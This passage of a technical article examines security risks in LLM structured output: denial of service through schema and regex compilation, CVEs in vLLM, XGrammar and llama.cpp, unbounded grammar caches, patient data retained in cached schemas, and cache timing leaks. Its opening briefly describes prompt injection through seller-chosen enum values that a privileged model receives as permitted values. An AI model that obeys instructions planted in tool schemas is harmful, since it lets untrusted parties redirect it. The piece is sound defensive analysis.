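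All of this assumes that trustworthy people wrote the schema and the tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues state this assumption for tool descriptions, but it doesn't hold for an agent that loads its tools from an unknown server. If an enum were built from shop names that sellers chose, as in the marketplace example, a seller could put an instruction in a shop name and the privileged model would receive it as a permitted value.

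## What risks come from compiling and storing schemas?

Before a model can follow a schema, the service has to compile it into a grammar. The caller often writes the schema, so the compiler runs on untrusted input. An unusual schema can make it take far too long, run out of memory or crash. Services also store the compiled grammar to save time on later requests, and any personal data in the schema is stored with it.

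### Why size is a poor guide to cost

Suppose a schema has one required field and 24 optional ones. Each optional field can be present or absent, so the number of possible combinations is

2²⁴ = 16,777,216

A compiler that wrote a separate rule for each combination would produce an enormous grammar. A better compiler writes 24 small rules like this one:

```
phone → nothing | , "phone": text
```

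If the fields have a fixed order, the engine only has to track which field the model wrote last. There are 25 possibilities, and from each one the model can go on to any later field or close the object, for a total of 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 possible steps. If the model could write the fields in any order, the engine would have to track every field written so far to prevent repeats, and the number of cases would return to 16,777,216. OpenAI and Anthropic both fix the order, which avoids this problem.

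Actual compilers don't always do this well. According to Anthropic, each optional field roughly doubles a portion of the grammar's state space, the set of positions the engine has to tell apart. Fields that accept more than one type are especially hard to compile because the work they add grows exponentially. Optional fields, nested objects and the number of tools also interact, so a schema can be hard to compile even if it has only a moderate number of each.

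A short schema can also take a lot of time and memory to compile if it contains a regular expression. Engines often convert the expression into a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each character it reads. In the worst case, a pattern with n positions needs 2ⁿ states. Ordinary patterns need far fewer, but an attacker could write one with only 50 positions that needs about a quadrillion, so limiting the pattern's length would not prevent the attack.

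### The limits that services publish

| Service | What it limits | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strict tools in a request | 20 |
| Anthropic | Optional fields in all the request's enforced schemas | 24 |
| Anthropic | Fields with more than one type in those schemas | 16 |
| Anthropic | Compilation time | 180 seconds |
| OpenAI | Fields in a schema | 5,000 |
| OpenAI | Levels of nesting | 10 |
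| OpenAI | Enum values in a schema | 1,000 |

OpenAI limits a schema's size, while Anthropic mostly limits features that multiply the work of compiling it, so a schema that works on one service may fail on the other. For example, OpenAI makes developers mark every field as required and suggests imitating an optional field by allowing `null`. A form with 20 such fields would exceed Anthropic's limit of 16 unless the developer made some of them optional. Google's service rejected most of the complex schemas in JSONSchemaBench, so developers should check its current limits before moving a large schema to Gemini.

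An agent with 20 strict tools can have only 24 optional fields across them, an average of 1.2 per tool. If it loads some of its tools from an outside server and marks them all as strict, a single tool with 25 optional fields makes the API reject the whole request, and the agent can't use its other tools either. Non-strict tools don't count toward the limit, so the developer could leave the outside tools non-strict and check their arguments in code.

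Anthropic also has internal limits on the size of the compiled grammar, so a schema can meet every published limit and still fail with an error that it is too complex. An application that builds its schema from a database might work for months, then stop when the database grows. Anthropic suggests making optional fields required, flattening nested objects or splitting the tools across several requests. Making optional fields required can be risky, because a model that has to fill a field may invent a value for it.

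### Flaws in open-source engines

Organizations that host their own models have to set such limits themselves. Since March 2025, CVE, a public catalog of software flaws, has listed at least a dozen related flaws in vLLM, XGrammar and llama.cpp. Most let a caller stop the service but don't expose anyone's data.

#### Patterns that take too long

vLLM lets a caller send a regular expression with a request. According to MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), it used to pass this pattern to XGrammar or Outlines with no time limit on compilation, so one request could hang a worker indefinitely. With Outlines, a check did block some advanced pattern features, but it didn't estimate how large the remaining patterns would become. Anthropic excludes the same features, and its separate time limit covers cases that such a check would miss.

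The vLLM developers fixed the flaw for those two engines in version 0.24.0. About five weeks after MITRE's record appeared, NVD's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, described the same flaw in lm-format-enforcer, another engine that vLLM can use. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, calls it a "missed sibling" of the earlier flaw. A single time limit applied to every engine would have prevented both.

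Attempts to make an engine faster can also slow it down. XGrammar 0.1.23 introduced an optimizer that was very slow on grammars of more than 100,000 characters, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025). A customer with a large schema could have triggered the slowdown by accident, since even OpenAI's limit on names and values is higher than 100,000 characters.

#### Inputs that crash the server

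Nested schemas can crash an engine. A program typically processes nested data with a function that calls itself once per level, and each call uses part of a fixed area of memory. If the nesting is too deep, or the rules refer back to themselves without end, that memory runs out and the operating system stops the program.

GCVE's *GHSA-5CMR-4PX5-23PC* (2025) describes a flaw in XGrammar triggered by grammars with infinite recursion, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) describes one triggered by grammars with many levels of nesting. The recursion flaw was in the project's public bug tracker before it got a security advisory. That advisory argues for a high severity rating because the flaw is easy to trigger and several tools pass their users' grammars to XGrammar. An ordinary compiler bug can thus become a security flaw when another program lets the public submit input to the compiler.

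llama.cpp has had similar trouble in the code that converts a schema into a grammar. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-52130* (2026) describes uncontrolled recursion there, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17501* (2026) describes a flaw in the same file that lets a remote caller exhaust the server's resources. When INCIBE published its entry on July 27, the fix was still waiting for the project to accept it. Debian's *CVE-2026-17501* listed the Linux distribution's llama.cpp package as vulnerable. For the recursion flaw, Debian's *CVE-2026-52130* gives the package's status as undetermined, so administrators who rely on that list can't tell whether they are affected.

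Some crashes needed only an invalid input, which a server should reject with an error. Tenable's *CVE-2025-48943* (2025) reports that an invalid regular expression crashed the vLLM server, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48942 vllm* (2025) reports a denial of service through an invalid JSON schema. A developer's typo could presumably have had the same effect as an attack. OSV's *GHSA-vrq3-r879-7m65* (2025) describes a related flaw that crashed the workers, after which everyone using the engine got server errors.

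One flaw in llama.cpp's grammar handler might have let attackers do more than cause an outage. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2069* (2026) classifies it as a stack-based buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a memory area. Such errors sometimes let an attacker run their own code. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity as fairly low, and an attacker needs local access to the machine. However, working attack code is public, so administrators should still install the patch.

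#### Caches that never stop growing

XGrammar caches compiled grammars in memory. Before version 0.1.18, this cache had no size limit, so a caller could fill the server's memory by sending many small requests, each with a different schema (see NVD's *CVE-2025-32381*). If each compiled grammar took up 5 megabytes, a caller sending ten new schemas per second would fill 64 gigabytes of free memory in about 21 minutes.

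Some legitimate customers also send many different schemas. The marketplace from the third section puts shop names in an enum, so its schema changes whenever a shop joins or leaves. Enough customers like this could fill a server's memory over a few weeks without any attack.

vLLM users were affected because XGrammar was the default engine. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* notes that the cache was built in and required, so administrators had to upgrade to vLLM 0.8.4. vLLM's older V0 design had a similar problem with Outlines, which stored its grammars on disk. OSV's *CVE-2025-29770* (2025) states that this cache was on by default. Choosing another engine did not help, because a caller could still select Outlines for an individual request, according to OpenCVE's *vLLM denial of service via outlines unbounded cache on disk* (2025).

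#### Severity and fixes

The table lists the main flaws in order of publication. Severity scores run from 0 to 10, but two versions of the scale are in use and can give the same flaw different scores. CVE-2026-17501, for example, scores 6.9 on version 4 and 5.3 on version 3.

| Flaw | Software | Effect | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29770 | vLLM with Outlines | Fills the disk | 6.5 (v3) | 0.8.0 |
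| CVE-2025-32381 | XGrammar | Fills memory | 6.5 (v3) | 0.1.18 |
| CVE-2025-48943 | vLLM | Crashes the server | Medium | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-57809 (the GCVE entry) | XGrammar | Recurses without end | High | 0.1.21 |
| CVE-2025-58446 | XGrammar | Compiles very slowly | 6.9 (v4) | 0.1.24 |
| CVE-2026-2069 | llama.cpp | Overflows a memory area | 4.8 (v4) | Patch 18993 |
| CVE-2026-25048 | XGrammar | Crashes | 8.7 (v4) | 0.1.32 |
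| CVE-2026-55574 | vLLM with XGrammar or Outlines | Hangs a worker | 8.7 (v4) | 0.24.0 |
| CVE-2026-17501 | llama.cpp | Exhausts resources | 6.9 (v4) | Pending on July 27 |
| CVE-2026-73556 | vLLM with lm-format-enforcer | Stalls structured output | 5.3 (v3) | 0.26.0 |
| CVE-2026-52130 | llama.cpp | Recurses without control | 7.5 (v3) | Affects b5693 and earlier |

Another reason the scores for the two vLLM pattern flaws differ is that the raters considered the loss of availability high for XGrammar and Outlines but low for lm-format-enforcer.

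These entries show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out. When MITRE published its record in July, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation in its assessment. The table also can't show whether commercial services are safer, because CVE entries mostly cover software that customers install themselves. Anthropic's time limit suggests that the company faces the same problem.

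### Running an engine more safely

An operator should put a time limit on compilation. Judging by Geng and colleagues' tests, a few seconds would be plenty for Guidance and llama.cpp, but Outlines would need more.

A time limit applies to one request, so a caller can still tie up processors by sending many. If an operator copied Anthropic's limit of 180 seconds, 20 hostile schemas an hour would keep one processor core busy all the time, and 640 would do the same to a 32-core server. The operator should also limit each customer's total compilation time.

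Compilation is safer in a separate process with its own memory limit, because a crash there ends one compilation and leaves the model running. The cache needs a maximum size. It should probably also have a quota for each customer, since otherwise one customer could push out everyone else's grammars and make the server compile them again. Callers shouldn't be able to choose the engine unless the operator has secured every available engine.

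Many applications can avoid most of this work. If a company uses only 30 schemas, it can compile them before release and let callers refer to them by number, so the server never compiles a schema supplied by a caller.

### How long a schema stays in the cache

Anthropic stores compiled schemas separately from messages. Under its zero data retention arrangement, it keeps no prompts or responses after the API returns the answer. But it caches schemas, including those of strict tools, for up to 24 hours after their last use, so a schema that a customer sends every few hours can stay in the cache for years.

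Cached schemas don't get the same protection as prompts and responses, which matters most for medical data. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, sets rules for protected health information, which is health data that can be linked to a person. Because of the difference in protection, Anthropic prohibits customers from putting this data in the schema, though they may use structured output for it. The prohibition specifically lists property names, enum values, `const` values and patterns. Titles and descriptions aren't listed, but the rule covers the whole schema definition, so developers shouldn't put patient data there either.

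### A clinic's list of patients

Suppose a clinic uses a model to file letters from laboratories. The program has to know which patient each letter is about. To stop the model from inventing a name, the developer puts the day's patients in an enum:

```json
"patient": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["Maria Keller", "Thomas Osei", "Ana Ruiz"]
}
```

If a clinic's schema restricts a field to three patients' names, it breaks Anthropic's rule against putting protected health information in schemas, but the program's behavior won't reveal the mistake. When the clinic treats only one illness, the list also reveals each patient's diagnosis. Compiling the schema doesn't hide the names, because the grammar must accept only those three, so anyone who obtains the grammar can work out the list.

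The developer can use codes instead:

```json
"patient": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["P1", "P2", "P3", "P4", "P5", "none"]
}
```

For each request, the program assigns the codes to patients and puts a list of the codes, names and dates of birth in the message with the letter. The model answers with a code, and the program looks up the patient. The personal data now appears only in message content, which has the full protection.

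The codes should be new for every request. The clinic's permanent patient numbers would be unsafe because each one always identifies the same person. If only three patients are on today's list, the schema still allows "P4", so the program has to treat an unassigned code as an error. The value "none" is for letters about people who aren't on the list. Without it, the mask would force the model to pick a patient who is on the list, and the clinic might file someone else's test results in that patient's record. Even with this option, the program should compare the name and date of birth in the letter with those in the record it has found.

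The new schema, which uses codes, also saves time and money because it stays the same every day. With names in the enum, every change to the list requires a new grammar. The conversation's prompt cache makes repeated text cheaper to process, but Anthropic discards it whenever the format changes.

Patient data can also get into a schema in less obvious ways. A developer might put a name in a `const` field to ensure that a record belongs to the right person, or write a pattern that accepts only one patient's number. Property names are probably the easiest to overlook. If a program needs a map from patients to test results, Anthropic's service requires the developer to declare every field name in advance, so the developer may be tempted to declare one field per patient. Anthropic recommends using a list of items instead, each with a `key` and a `value`, so that the model writes the names in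 its response and the schema doesn't need to contain them.

Anthropic's 24-hour retention period doesn't apply to other providers. A clinic that uses another provider should ask how long it keeps schemas and compiled grammars, whether its zero-retention terms cover them, and whether its agreement on health data excludes them. A clinic that hosts its own model still faces the problem. If it ran an affected version of vLLM with Outlines, it would have stored its patients' names on disk in compiled form, in a cache with no size limit, possibly without anyone there knowing the cache existed.

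### When customers share a cache

A cache can also reveal information through its speed. On Anthropic's service, the first request with a new schema is much slower than later ones. The difference may be smaller on OpenAI's service. One passage in its guide describes a delay on the first request with any schema, while another limits the delay to fine-tuned models.

If a provider used one cache for all its customers, someone who sent a schema for the first time and got a fast response could infer that someone else had recently used the same one. Anthropic's guide to structured output doesn't specify whether customers share compiled grammars. This risk is inferred from how caches work, and it would be hard to exploit against most schemas because the attacker would have to guess the whole structure exactly, including every enum value. Each guess would also add that schema to the cache, so repeating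 it soon afterwards would get a fast response whether or not another customer had used it.

Guessing a schema is more realistic when the attacker already knows almost all of it. Suppose many clinics use the same commercial software, whose schema is public except for one patient's name in a `const` field. An attacker who suspects that a certain person is a patient could test this with one request, though the result wouldn't show which clinic had sent the schema. A provider can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, but it must then compile popular schemas many times. The clinic can also prevent it by using the codes, because its schema then contains nothing worth guessing.
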